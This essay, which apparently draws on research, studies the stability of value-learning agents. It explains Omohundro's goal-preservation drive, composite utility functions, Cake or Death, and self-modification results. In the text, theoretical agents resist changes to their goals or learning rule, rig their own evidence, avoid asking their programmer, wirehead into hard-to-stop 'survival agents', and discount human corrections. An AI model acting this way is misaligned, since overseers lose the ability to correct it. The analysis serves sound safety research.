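# Stability in agents that learn their own utility function

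## Agents that are uncertain about what to value

A value learner is an artificial agent that starts out unsure of its own goals. The usual formal model of a rational agent has one fixed utility function, which measures how good each outcome is, and the agent tries to maximize it. A value learner instead has several candidate utility functions and assigns each a probability of being correct. It weights the candidates by these probabilities when choosing actions, and updates the probabilities as it gets evidence. Dewey (2011) proposed and named this design in *Learning What to Value*.

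These agents are attractive because nobody has to write down their goal in advance. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes how a goal written in advance can go wrong. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a more capable system to bring about as much of it as possible. Soares points out that the best way to score well on that goal is to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Dewey instead criticised reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a reward signal, because such an agent's goal is to maximise expected reward, which is different from human goals.

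However, an agent whose goal changes with the evidence may pursue one thing today and another tomorrow, and it may know this in advance. Determining whether such an agent is stable, and in what sense, requires a little decision theory.

### Utility, histories and updating

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with larger numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone about to take a long walk assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. The chance of rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent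 that maximises expected utility takes the umbrella.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three utilities are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the walker ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now scores higher, at 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Multiplying every utility by ten never changes which action is best under a single utility function, but it gives that function more weight when an agent averages it with another. Value learners average candidate utility functions all the time, so their designers have to decide how the candidates compare in size.

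The remaining terms concern what an agent does and sees. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor.

- A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations: the child asked the mother and heard "banker".
- A policy is a rule that picks the next action after any history so far: ask the mother, then follow her advice.
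- A prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before it has any evidence: one quarter for each of the four combinations of answers that the two parents might give.
- Bayesian updating is the rule for revising those probabilities: after the mother says "banker", the child drops the two combinations in which she says "doctor".

In symbols, Bayesian updating is

$$P(\mu \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid \mu)\,P(\mu)}{P(h)}$$

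Here μ is one possibility for how the world works, h is the history, P(μ) is the prior probability of μ, and P(h | μ) is the probability that μ gave to the history that occurred. P(h) is the overall probability of that history, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. All these probabilities take the child's choice of whom to ask as given. The mother's answer was certain under two of the four combinations and impossible under the other two, so P(h) was 1/2. The probability of each remaining combination rises from 1/4 to (1 × 1/4) ÷ 1/2 = 1/2. The child now knows what the mother thinks but not what the father thinks.

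An ordinary agent updates in this way on facts only. Its picture of the world changes while its utility function stays put.

### Why an agent protects its goals

A sufficiently capable agent can change its own software, but *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Such an agent judges every action, including rewriting its utility function, by how well it serves the function it has now. A rewrite would make all its later behaviour serve something else, which is nearly always worse according to the current function. The agent therefore leaves its utility function alone and resists anyone who tries to alter it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. The robot would resist being made to care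 about checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, uses a theorem from economics to explain why we should expect an agent to have a utility function. Under the theorem, an agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximiser is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off. A system that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove such flaws. It also has a reason to state its goals explicitly and protect them, because otherwise a mutation or a malicious suggestion might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them.

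The talk also lists exceptions. An agent whose utility function rewards it for having a different function stored inside it will switch to that function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and show this to its opponents to deter them. Omohundro's later essay adds that a system under duress, such as one that has become very poor, might accept payment to adopt a marketer's goals. These cases all fit the rule behind the argument, because each change rates well under the agent's present utility function.

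*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proved a version of the claim for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) removed the requirement of a strict gain and showed that such an agent's later actions remain optimal by its original utility function, whatever modifications it makes. The proof requires the agent to foresee how a modification will change its later behaviour and to score that behaviour by its present utility function. An agent that lacks this foresight may damage its goals by accident. An agent that scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment has an incentive to install one that gives everything the maximum score. In one of the paper's examples, a chess program does this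 by typing a command into a faulty text interface.

Some philosophers dispute the premise that reason requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal does not neglect any goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, an online defence of the argument, grants that an agent is normally more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, and claims only that giving one up is not irrational. That may well be right about what rationality forbids, but it has less force against the formal models, in which an agent takes whichever action scores highest under the utility function it has when it chooses. Dropping the goal is one of those actions, and it scores badly under that function. Gallow, who also uses decision theory, finds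 in *Instrumental Divergence* a bias towards preserving desires even in agents whose desires are picked at random.

The argument is a problem for a designer who wants an agent's values to change, as Soares shows by returning to the example of the animatronic figures. Suppose a system currently gives high ratings to a world full of them. It predicts that more training data would lower those ratings, and that it would then build fewer of the figures. If it can also delete the part of itself that learns from training data, doing so may be the action it currently rates highest. Everitt and colleagues list the same problem among the limits of their result, noting that a foresighted agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

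Starting the agent with no values would not help. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) observes that such an agent has no motive to do anything, even learn. The agent must therefore have some values before it starts learning new ones, and most values give it a reason to stop that learning. Learning facts is different, because an agent rarely does worse by its own standards when its beliefs become more accurate.

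### Dewey's value learner

Omohundro's argument assumes that learning would replace the agent's current goal. A designer can try to make this assumption false by giving the agent a goal something like "do well according to whichever of these utility functions is correct". Learning which one is correct then helps the agent achieve that goal.

This is roughly what Dewey proposed. The agent has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each of them given its history. With plainer symbols than Dewey's, it chooses its next action by the formula

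$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{h} P(h \mid e, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

- A is the set of actions open to the agent, a is one of them, and a\* is the one it chooses. "arg max" means: take the action for which everything to the right comes out largest.
- e is the history so far.
- h is a complete history, which begins with e and a and runs to the end of the period the agent cares about. The first sum goes over all such histories.
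- P(h | e, a) is the probability that events will unfold as h, given the history so far and the action under consideration. It is a factual prediction, though the facts include the agent's own later actions.
- U is one utility function in the pool, and U(h) is the score it gives to the complete history h. The second sum goes over the whole pool.
- P(U | h) is the probability that U is the correct utility function, given everything that happens in h.

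For each complete history, the second sum averages the candidates' scores, weighting each candidate by its probability given that history. The first sum is then ordinary expected utility. If the pool contains a single function with probability 1, the formula reduces to that of an agent with a fixed goal.

The agent learns about values only through the learning rule, P(U | h), which the designer must supply. Dewey claims only that the agent can learn any initially unknown utility function if people tell it what counts as evidence about that function, and "correct" has no deeper meaning here. Armstrong, whose formula is nearly identical, stresses that the probabilities are descriptive. They reflect what the agent's programmers have made relevant to its values and need not correspond to any objective moral truth. He also notes that the agent need not store every candidate separately if it can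 calculate or estimate the weighted sum. His formula conditions on worlds rather than histories, and he criticizes Dewey for not distinguishing between worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, uses a deliberately silly example to show how the formula creates a motive to learn. An agent values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. If it considers the two equally likely, its utility estimate (the probability-weighted average of the candidates) for cake is 9. Suppose it can choose between cake and a pie worth 9.2 in either case. Without further information, it takes the pie. If it could first find out who shot whom, it would take the cake half the time, for 10, and the pie the other half, for an average of 9.6. A reliable history book is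 therefore worth up to 0.4 to this agent, without anyone having to give it a separate desire for moral inquiry.

### Uncertainty that no observation can settle

The history book has value only because some possible discovery would change what the agent does. Suppose instead that the correct utility function depends on a fair quantum coin. Someone tosses the coin inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy the box and its contents. If the coin came up heads, the correct function is U<sub>1</sub>; if tails, U<sub>2</sub>. No trace of the result survives. As Arbital explains, an agent that sees no way of ever finding out will behave from then on as if it had the single, constant utility function

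$$0.5 \cdot U_1 + 0.5 \cdot U_2$$

Dewey's formula gives the same result. Each candidate has probability 0.5 after every possible history, so the second sum is always 0.5 U<sub>1</sub>(h) + 0.5 U<sub>2</sub>(h). The agent therefore behaves exactly like one designed from the start to maximise the average. In the cake example, with the history books and every other trace gone, the value of cake stays at 9 and the agent takes the pie. The same holds for any learning rule that assigns the same probabilities after every history, even if the candidates' probabilities are unequal. Uncertainty about values affects behaviour only if some possible observation would change the probabilities.

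A value learner whose probabilities do shift is moving towards what Yudkowsky, in *Ideal target*, calls its ideal target, the utility function it would arrive at after updating on all possible evidence. If chocolate is worth 8 when the sky is blue and 5 when it is not, an agent that is 90 per cent sure of a blue sky values chocolate at 7.7 now, but if the sky is in fact blue, chocolate is worth 8 under its ideal target. Yudkowsky also defines the ideal target as the candidate that is correct in the actual world, and usually the two definitions agree. They differ in the case of the destroyed coin, which has a definite result, heads or tails, although all the evidence the agent could ever collect leaves it at the average. The definition in terms of evidence is more useful for predicting behaviour, since an agent cannot act on a fact that leaves no evidence.

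An agent of this kind may revise its utility estimate many times on the way to its ideal target, but it may still be stable in that its learning rule, P(U | h), never changes. Scoring every complete history by the estimate the rule assigns to it gives one fixed function over histories, the composite utility function. A separate question is whether the agent will manipulate its evidence. It cannot change past events, but it may well be able to change what a parent or a programmer tells it. If one candidate utility function is much easier to satisfy than the others, the agent could gain by bringing about a history in which that function comes out as correct.

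## What stays fixed while the utility estimate changes

### Three kinds of stability

A value learner can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. Three properties in particular are easy to confuse:

- Constant estimate: the candidate utility functions keep the same probabilities whatever the agent observes.
- No predictable drift: the estimate moves, but the agent's best forecast of its later estimate is always the estimate it has now.
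- Fixed rule: the function P(U | h), which turns histories into probabilities, stays the same however much the probabilities move.

An agent with a single ordinary utility function has all three. A value learner normally lacks a constant estimate, because learning about values means changing the estimate. The exceptions are cases like the destroyed coin, where no observation gives evidence on the question.

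Whether the estimate drifts predictably depends on the learning rule and on what the agent already believes. The child who considers all four combinations of parental answers equally likely starts with an estimate halfway between the banker's utility function and the doctor's. Asking either parent will move the estimate all the way to one of those two functions, with equal probability, so the average of the two possible results is the starting estimate. This makes the estimate a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Armstrong and colleagues show that the estimate is a martingale whenever the learning rule is unriggable, meaning that the rule's expected result is the same whatever the agent does. Their rule assigns probabilities only to complete histories, so it does not directly supply an estimate partway through. If the rule is unriggable, however, the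 expected final estimate does not depend on the agent's plans, so it can serve as the current estimate.

Now suppose the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". In one version of the example, the rule gives each career a probability of one half until the child asks a parent. A child who plans to ask the mother therefore knows in advance that the estimate will move from one half to "banker". The rule is still the same as before, and the answer of the first parent asked determines the final estimate.

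A value learner can thus have a fixed rule whether or not its estimate drifts. This can be called stability because a fixed rule, together with fixed candidates, gives the agent a single fixed utility function over histories. The term may still seem generous, since most people would not say that a person who changed their goals every week on a fixed timetable had stable goals.

### One function behind the changing estimates

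Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy as the score the agent can expect from it according to the utility function it will have learned by the end. This amounts to Dewey's formula with a policy, π, in place of a single action. The second sum in that formula depends only on the complete history h. The candidate functions are fixed, the learning rule is fixed, and the agent's current estimate does not appear. For each complete history the sum therefore comes to one number, which someone with enough computing power could work out before the agent had done anything. Writing Ū(h) for that number gives

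$$\bar{U}(h) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

and the value of a policy, given the history so far, e, becomes

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid e, \pi)\, \bar{U}(h)$$

This is the expected utility of a policy for an agent with the single utility function Ū, the composite utility function. (Armstrong and colleagues speak of reward functions and write R where these formulas have U.)

In the child's case, the paper sets the banker's function at 10 for every history and the doctor's function at 1, because banking is the easier career to do well in.

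| Complete history | Probability of the banker's function | Probability of the doctor's function | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks mother, hears "banker" | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Asks mother, hears "doctor" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks father, hears "banker" | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Asks father, hears "doctor" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When a parent answers, the child's estimate jumps, but no entry in the last column changes. The child has only found out which row it is in. Similarly, when the walker deciding about an umbrella looks at the clouds, the probability of rain changes, but getting wet is still worth 0.

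*Value learners & wireheading*, an online essay on Dewey's design, gives an example in which the composite function and the current estimate recommend different actions. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The correct utility function favours the customer's actual location, and the drone starts with equal weight on both. It can find out where the customer is at a small loss of utility. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, one to the wrong place is worth 0, and finding out subtracts 0.1. If the drone judged its options by its current estimate, either delivery would be worth 0.5, and finding out first would only reduce this to 0.4. Under the composite function, finding out and then going to the right place scores 0.9, so the drone finds out. The essay concludes that making an agent's utility function depend on its history "just gives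 you back a utility function".

### Why the agent protects its learning rule

Omohundro argued that an agent with a fixed goal judges any change to that goal by its current goal, and so usually rejects the change. This argument needs four premises, and it should also apply to a value learner, with the learning rule in place of the goal, because a value learner's composite function is fixed.

1. The agent takes whichever action leads to the best complete histories on average, as scored by its present composite function.
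2. Changing the learning rule is one of the actions open to the agent, and the agent can predict how the change would affect its later choices.
3. The present composite function also scores the histories in which the change happens. An edit alters the probabilities that the agent will calculate afterwards, but it does not alter the score that the present rule gives to the resulting history.
4. After the change, the agent would choose its actions by a different composite function. By the present function, those actions can at best equal what the agent would have done without the change, and they will usually do worse.

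The agent will therefore leave its learning rule alone unless changing it brings some separate benefit, such as a payment, that outweighs the loss. For the same reason, it will resist other people's attempts to replace the rule. The designer does not have to add an explicit penalty for tampering to the utility function, a lesson Everitt and colleagues draw for value learning from their own result on self-modification.

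A small invented example illustrates the premises. An agent considers two utility functions, U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub>, equally likely to be correct. A free and perfectly reliable signal will soon reveal which is correct. The agent will then choose one of three acts.

| Act | Score under U<sub>1</sub> | Score under U<sub>2</sub> | Average at 50–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
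| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the signal arrives, the agent can edit its learning rule. It compares three options, scoring each by its current rule.

- Keep the rule. The agent will take C if the signal favours U<sub>1</sub> and D if it favours U<sub>2</sub>. Either way it scores 1, so this option is worth 1.
- Freeze the estimate at 50–50. The agent will ignore the signal and take the compromise, because 0.6 beats 0.5. The compromise scores 0.6 whichever function is correct, so this option is worth 0.6.
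- Install certainty in U<sub>1</sub>. The agent will take C whatever the signal shows. The present rule scores this at 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so this option is worth 0.5.

The agent keeps its rule. If it chose the third option, it would later rate its own behaviour at 1, because it would be certain of U<sub>1</sub> and would be doing what U<sub>1</sub> recommends. By premise 3, that later rating does not count towards the decision, because the agent decides now, with its present rule.

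If the signal favours U<sub>1</sub>, the agent that kept its rule also becomes certain of U<sub>1</sub> and takes C. It therefore accepts from evidence the same change of estimate that it refused from an edit. The signal makes the agent certain of U<sub>1</sub> only in histories where U<sub>1</sub> is correct under the present rule, whereas the edit would make it certain in all histories, including the half in which U<sub>2</sub> is correct. The agent protects the connection between the evidence and the estimate.

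How much the agent would give up to protect the rule depends on how much it still has to learn. The signal is worth 0.4 to the agent, the difference between 1 and 0.6. If reading the signal lowered its utility by more than that, the agent would take the compromise without reading it. Freezing the estimate would then be harmless, as it would be after the agent had read the signal. An edit that made the agent certain of the wrong function would still be harmful, and the agent would resist it.

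London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, to agents that refine their own values. The paper proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. This supports the preference for keeping the learning rule over freezing the estimate. Showing that an agent should also refuse to swap its rule for a different one that learns still requires the four premises.

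### Does everything maximise some function?

One objection is that "it maximises an unchanging function of histories" is true of almost anything. Any system counts as a perfect maximiser of the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it does what it actually does and 0 to all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses this point, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah had used in his own argument, and gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

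*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online response to Shah, summarises his argument that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The response accepts this as technically sound but argues that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behaviour.

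A designer supplies the candidates and the learning rule that make up a value learner's composite function beforehand, and the agent uses them to choose its actions. We can therefore use the function to make predictions that could turn out false. In the example, an agent maximising the composite function should refuse to freeze its estimate while the signal is free. It should also ignore a signal that is right less than 60 per cent of the time, because following it would score less than the compromise. The objection would succeed if the composite function were just a summary of the agent's observed behaviour, as the twitching creature's utility function is. We can write down that creature's function only after watching it twitch, so we cannot use the function to predict how the creature would respond to an offer to edit its brain.

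If nobody can work out the rule from a system's design, a researcher would have to test whether a proposed composite function fits its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) introduces a measure that might help, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a given utility function. The paper also extends the measure to cases where the function is unknown. Its algorithms are for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A composite function depends on the whole history, so the researcher would first have to include the relevant evidence in the state. Armstrong and colleagues did something like this to train agents on a grid version of the child's problem, combining 12 positions with three states of belief (banker, doctor or undecided) to make 36 states.

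This reply answers only part of the objection. A system may revise its apparent goals in response to evidence without containing anything that works like P(U | h). Describing the system as a maximiser of some function of histories may then be correct but useless, and the argument gives no reason to expect the system to protect a learning rule.

### Damage and approximation

The learning rule in the formula is a mathematical function, which nothing can damage, but a real machine stores the rule in memory, where a hardware fault, an intruder or a programmer could change it. The rule may therefore not be fixed in practice.

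The argument is about what the agent will try to do while the rule is intact, and does not claim that the rule will survive. The agent has reason to keep backups, check for errors and guard its memory, just as an agent with a fixed goal does. If these precautions fail, the agent has no tendency to return to its old rule. Suppose a fault freezes the estimate at 50–50 in the example, and an engineer offers to repair it before the signal arrives. After the repair, the agent would take either C or D, depending on the signal. The damaged agent scores both at 0.5 whatever the signal shows, so it values the repair at 0.5 and staying as it is, with the compromise, at 0.6. It therefore turns down the repair by the same reasoning that would have led it to avoid the damage.

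Approximation is arguably a bigger problem, because it can undermine the rule without any fault or intruder. No real machine can add up scores over every complete history, so designers must use shortcuts, which may make premise 1 false. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, say ten. At the next step it will again look ten steps ahead, which includes a moment its present calculation leaves out. The agent would do better by its present calculation if it looked nine steps ahead next time, then eight, and so on, so it has a reason to modify itself.

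A comment under the essay gives a human example. A hedonist who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan due after that and plans to spend it all on pleasure. He then realises that in two years he will care about the three years following that point, and will be too worried about repayment to enjoy himself. By his present standards, the best plan includes some way of stopping his future self from worrying.

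Neither agent has a stable composite function to protect, because what it maximises changes with the date. According to the essay, value learners have attractive properties but "do not play well with approximation". This seems to me a fair limit on the argument.

 A designer who wanted the learning rule to last would need a shortcut that aims at the same target at every step.

### Agents that erode their own ability to learn

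Research on self-improving software raises a different doubt, which is that agents can ruin their own learning by maximising utility. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study learners that can change their own algorithms, internal representations and even the procedure by which they approve changes. In their model, an agent makes an edit whenever it can prove from its limited evidence that the edit immediately raises its utility. They use the term "utility-learning tension" for the mismatch between this test and the conditions that learning requires.

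One example is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It can raise the polynomial's degree, which lets the curve bend more often. A higher degree always allows at least as good a fit to the existing data, so each increase can look like an improvement. But a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any labels on those points, and a good fit is then no evidence that it will classify new points correctly.

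The paper's main theorem makes this precise using the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible labelling. Here, the family contains every classifier the agent could ever reach through its edits. If its VC dimension is finite, some number of examples is enough to make near-best accuracy highly probable, whatever the source of the data. Otherwise, no number of examples is enough for every source. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. It is also a worst-case result, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern deep learning often does far better than such results suggest.

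These agents fail to protect their learning because they judge edits by immediate utility. A value learner that satisfies the four premises judges edits by complete histories, so it counts the learning it would lose later. Suppose that freezing the estimate in the earlier example also saved computing time worth 0.05 under both utility functions. An agent that looked only at the immediate effect would accept the edit to gain the 0.05. The value learner would refuse, because the composite function assigns 0.65 to the edit and 1 to keeping the rule.

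That answers the objection for an ideal agent, but real agents may not have enough foresight. The polynomial learner could care about the long run and still make the mistake, because it has to predict the effects of an edit from the same limited data that make the edit look good. A value learner could also keep P(U | h) intact but get worse at predicting which histories its actions will lead to, and so apply the right standard badly.

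Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard called Two-Gate, which allows an agent to make an edit only if the edit reduces error on separate test data by more than a set margin and the new classifiers stay within a family whose flexibility has a limit fixed in advance. Under their assumptions, each accepted edit very probably reduces the true error rate. The safeguard itself needs protection, since an agent that maximises utility may have a reason to weaken it. They suggest making it unchangeable, enforcing it from outside or adding a further gate to guard it, but do not claim to have solved the resulting regress. The gate restricts how an agent pursues its utility function, whereas a value learner's learning rule is part of the composite function by which it judges every edit, including edits to the rule.

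Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to human correction in a follow-up paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and corrections from people. Over a series of edits, it gives the corrections less and less weight. It keeps improving at its task, and tests of its current behaviour may reveal no problem, but the same amount of correction changes it less. The authors call the ability it is losing "teachability". Their evidence is theoretical apart from a small synthetic study, and they do not claim to have validated the idea in deployed systems.

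A value learner that ignored corrections would gradually freeze its utility estimate. Whether it has a reason to ignore them depends on its learning rule. If the rule treats corrections as evidence about the correct utility function, ignoring one the agent has already received will lower its composite score. Otherwise, a correction is just another attempt to interfere with the agent, and it has a reason to resist. Even when the rule treats corrections as evidence, the agent may gain by preventing anyone from issuing them.

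### An intact rule with chosen evidence

Suppose a child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a history with a composite score of 10, and asking the father leads to a score of 1, so the child asks the mother. The child has not edited its learning rule and would refuse to do so. Protecting the rule and choosing what evidence it receives both maximise the composite function. Armstrong notes that an agent that learns its values while already acting on its current ones has many opportunities to influence the learning process.

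Armstrong and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the composite function whether the learning rule behind it is riggable. For example, a second agent could have only one utility function and always be certain of it. This function gives 10 to any history in which a parent says "banker" and 1 to any history in which a parent says "doctor". The agent has nothing to learn about its values, so it has no learning to manipulate. Yet its composite function matches the child's in every row of the table, and with the same beliefs about the parents it would make the same choice. The second agent asks the mother simply to pursue its goal. The child does too, even though its question was supposed to be a way of finding out which career to want.

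## Whether present or future values should judge future actions

An agent that maximises its composite utility function will accept a loss to find out what it should value, as the delivery drone did, but one small change to the formula makes it avoid finding out. Armstrong shows this with an example called "Cake or Death", after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it should value giving people cake and a 50% chance that it should value killing them. If cake is correct, each cake is worth 1 and deaths are worth nothing; if death is correct, these values are swapped. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before it acts, it can ask its programmer which is correct without losing anything, and the answer will leave no doubt.

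The agent can foresee three possible worlds:

- w<sub>1</sub>: it asks, hears "cake" and bakes one cake.
- w<sub>2</sub>: it asks, hears "death" and causes three deaths.
- w<sub>3</sub>: it does not ask. It still gives each function a weight of one half, so it causes three deaths, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.5 × 1.

Whether it asks depends on how it scores these worlds.

| World | Score by the agent's present estimate | Score by the function that is correct in that world |
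|---|---|---|
| w<sub>1</sub> (hears "cake") | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 1 |
| w<sub>2</sub> (hears "death") | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 3 |
| w<sub>3</sub> (does not ask) | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1.5, since neither function is confirmed |

Asking leads to w<sub>1</sub> or w<sub>2</sub> with equal probability. By the present estimate, asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent kills three people without asking whether it should. With the scores in the last column, asking is worth (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks. This second calculation appears in *Cake, or death!*, an earlier online post on the example.

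The agent that asks uses Armstrong's version of Dewey's formula:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w)$$

Here w is a world, which serves as a complete history, and C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function. The last term is the learning rule. The agent that refuses to ask uses the same formula with P(C(u) | w) replaced by P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence so far and the action under consideration. An agent considering whether to ask does not yet know what it will hear, so this probability is 0.5 for both functions, and the faulty formula uses 0.5 even in w<sub>1</sub>, where the programmer has said "cake". Armstrong reports that this substitution is common and easy to make without noticing.

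The faulty agent is still willing to learn facts, because u(w) varies from world to world. If it planned to bake, it would check that the oven worked. But the weights on the utility functions stay at their present values, so learning about values looks useless at best. The agent's present estimate cannot score anything it does after hearing the answer higher than the act it would choose now. In this example, the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to stop the programmer from volunteering the answer. It protects its own uncertainty much as Omohundro's agents protect their goals.

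### Three ways to score an edit

Armstrong generally advises that an agent use its future values to assess its future actions. Taken literally, this can go badly wrong. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that can rewrite their own utility functions. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its utility function for the next step. The agent can make any edit at any time, which a real machine could not do. Each moment has a utility between 0 and 1, and each step into the future multiplies a moment's weight by a constant γ below 1. The largest possible total is then 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

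A chess program might find a way to install a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good play originally earns 0.6 at each of ten moments, for a total of 6, and careless play earns 0.1, for a total of 1. After the edit, the program would have no reason to play well.

| Agent | Function that scores later moments | Source of later moves, as the agent predicts them | Value of no edit | Value of the edit |
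|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either its old or its new way of choosing | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its old way of choosing | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its new way of choosing | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit deliberately, because a score of 1 at every moment is the highest possible. At worst, it becomes what Everitt and colleagues call a survival agent, which cares only about continuing to exist and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

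The ignorant agent does not account for how the edit would change its later moves. It expects to keep playing good chess either way, so it is indifferent to the edit and may make it or any other, including one that damages its circuits. A designer could produce such an agent by modelling it as separate from the world it acts on, so that in the model no action can affect the agent.

Only the realistic agent declines to edit its utility function. It is the only one that meets both conditions of Everitt and colleagues' safety proof, because it foresees the effects of its edits and judges the future by its current utility function. The proof does not cover the agent's behavior in situations it never reaches. It also does not cover tampering with the chessboard program to report false wins, which would change the agent's evidence but not its utility function.

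### Which function is the current one

Armstrong's faulty agent also judges its later acts by its current values, and it refuses to learn. The hedonistic agent, which appears to follow Armstrong's advice, ruins itself.

There is no conflict if "current utility function" means the composite utility function, which already contains the later estimates. Using this function, the agent scores w<sub>1</sub> at 1 and w<sub>2</sub> at 3 before it has asked anything. The faulty agent instead scores every world with its current estimate, a half-and-half mixture.

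Everitt and colleagues' framework allows this reading. Their utility functions take histories as input, and they mention Dewey's value learning as one way to supply such a function. They also observe that an ordinary learning algorithm follows a single policy from histories to actions, so it does not modify that policy when experience changes what it does in a given situation. In the same way, a value learner keeps a single utility function over histories as it learns. Their warning that a realistic agent may turn itself into a non-learner applies to designs in which learning changes the utility function itself.

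"Future values" is ambiguous too. In w<sub>1</sub> the agent comes to value cake because it applies its present learning rule to the programmer's answer. A hedonistic agent counts its later values however it came to hold them. To separate the two readings, suppose that the agent in Cake or Death can also skip the question and edit itself to be certain that death is correct, after which it will cause three deaths.

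| Option | Present estimate | Whatever values the agent ends up with | Composite function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not ask | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Edit itself to value death | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The composite function scores the edit at 1.5 because the programmer has given no answer in that world, so the present rule still gives each candidate a probability of one half. Of the three standards, only the composite function ranks asking highest.

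The two papers' advice conflicts for some designs. Armstrong mentions that value change can also look like a series of agents, each using new information to decide its successor's values. If each agent has only its own utility function, with no rule connecting it to the next agent's, a realistic agent will refuse to hand over to a successor with different values. An agent that instead scored the handover by its successor's values would be hedonistic, and would prefer whichever successor had the values that were easiest to satisfy. The two papers' advice agrees only if the designer builds the learning rule into the utility function from the start.

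### Good's theorem

In Cake or Death, the agent benefits from learning about values once it scores its options properly. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a similar, quite general result about facts: free evidence cannot lower the expected utility of a decision. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the statistician L. J. Savage had already proved a form of the theorem, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s.

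Suppose an agent can choose one of several acts A<sub>j</sub> now, or first look at the result of a free experiment and then choose. The possible results are e<sub>k</sub>, and EU(A<sub>j</sub> | e<sub>k</sub>) is the expected utility of an act once the agent has updated on e<sub>k</sub>. An agent that chooses now must take the same act whatever the result would have been, so the value of choosing now is

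$$\max_j \sum_k P(e_k)\, EU(A_j \mid e_k)$$

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, which is worth

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\, \max_j EU(A_j \mid e_k)$$

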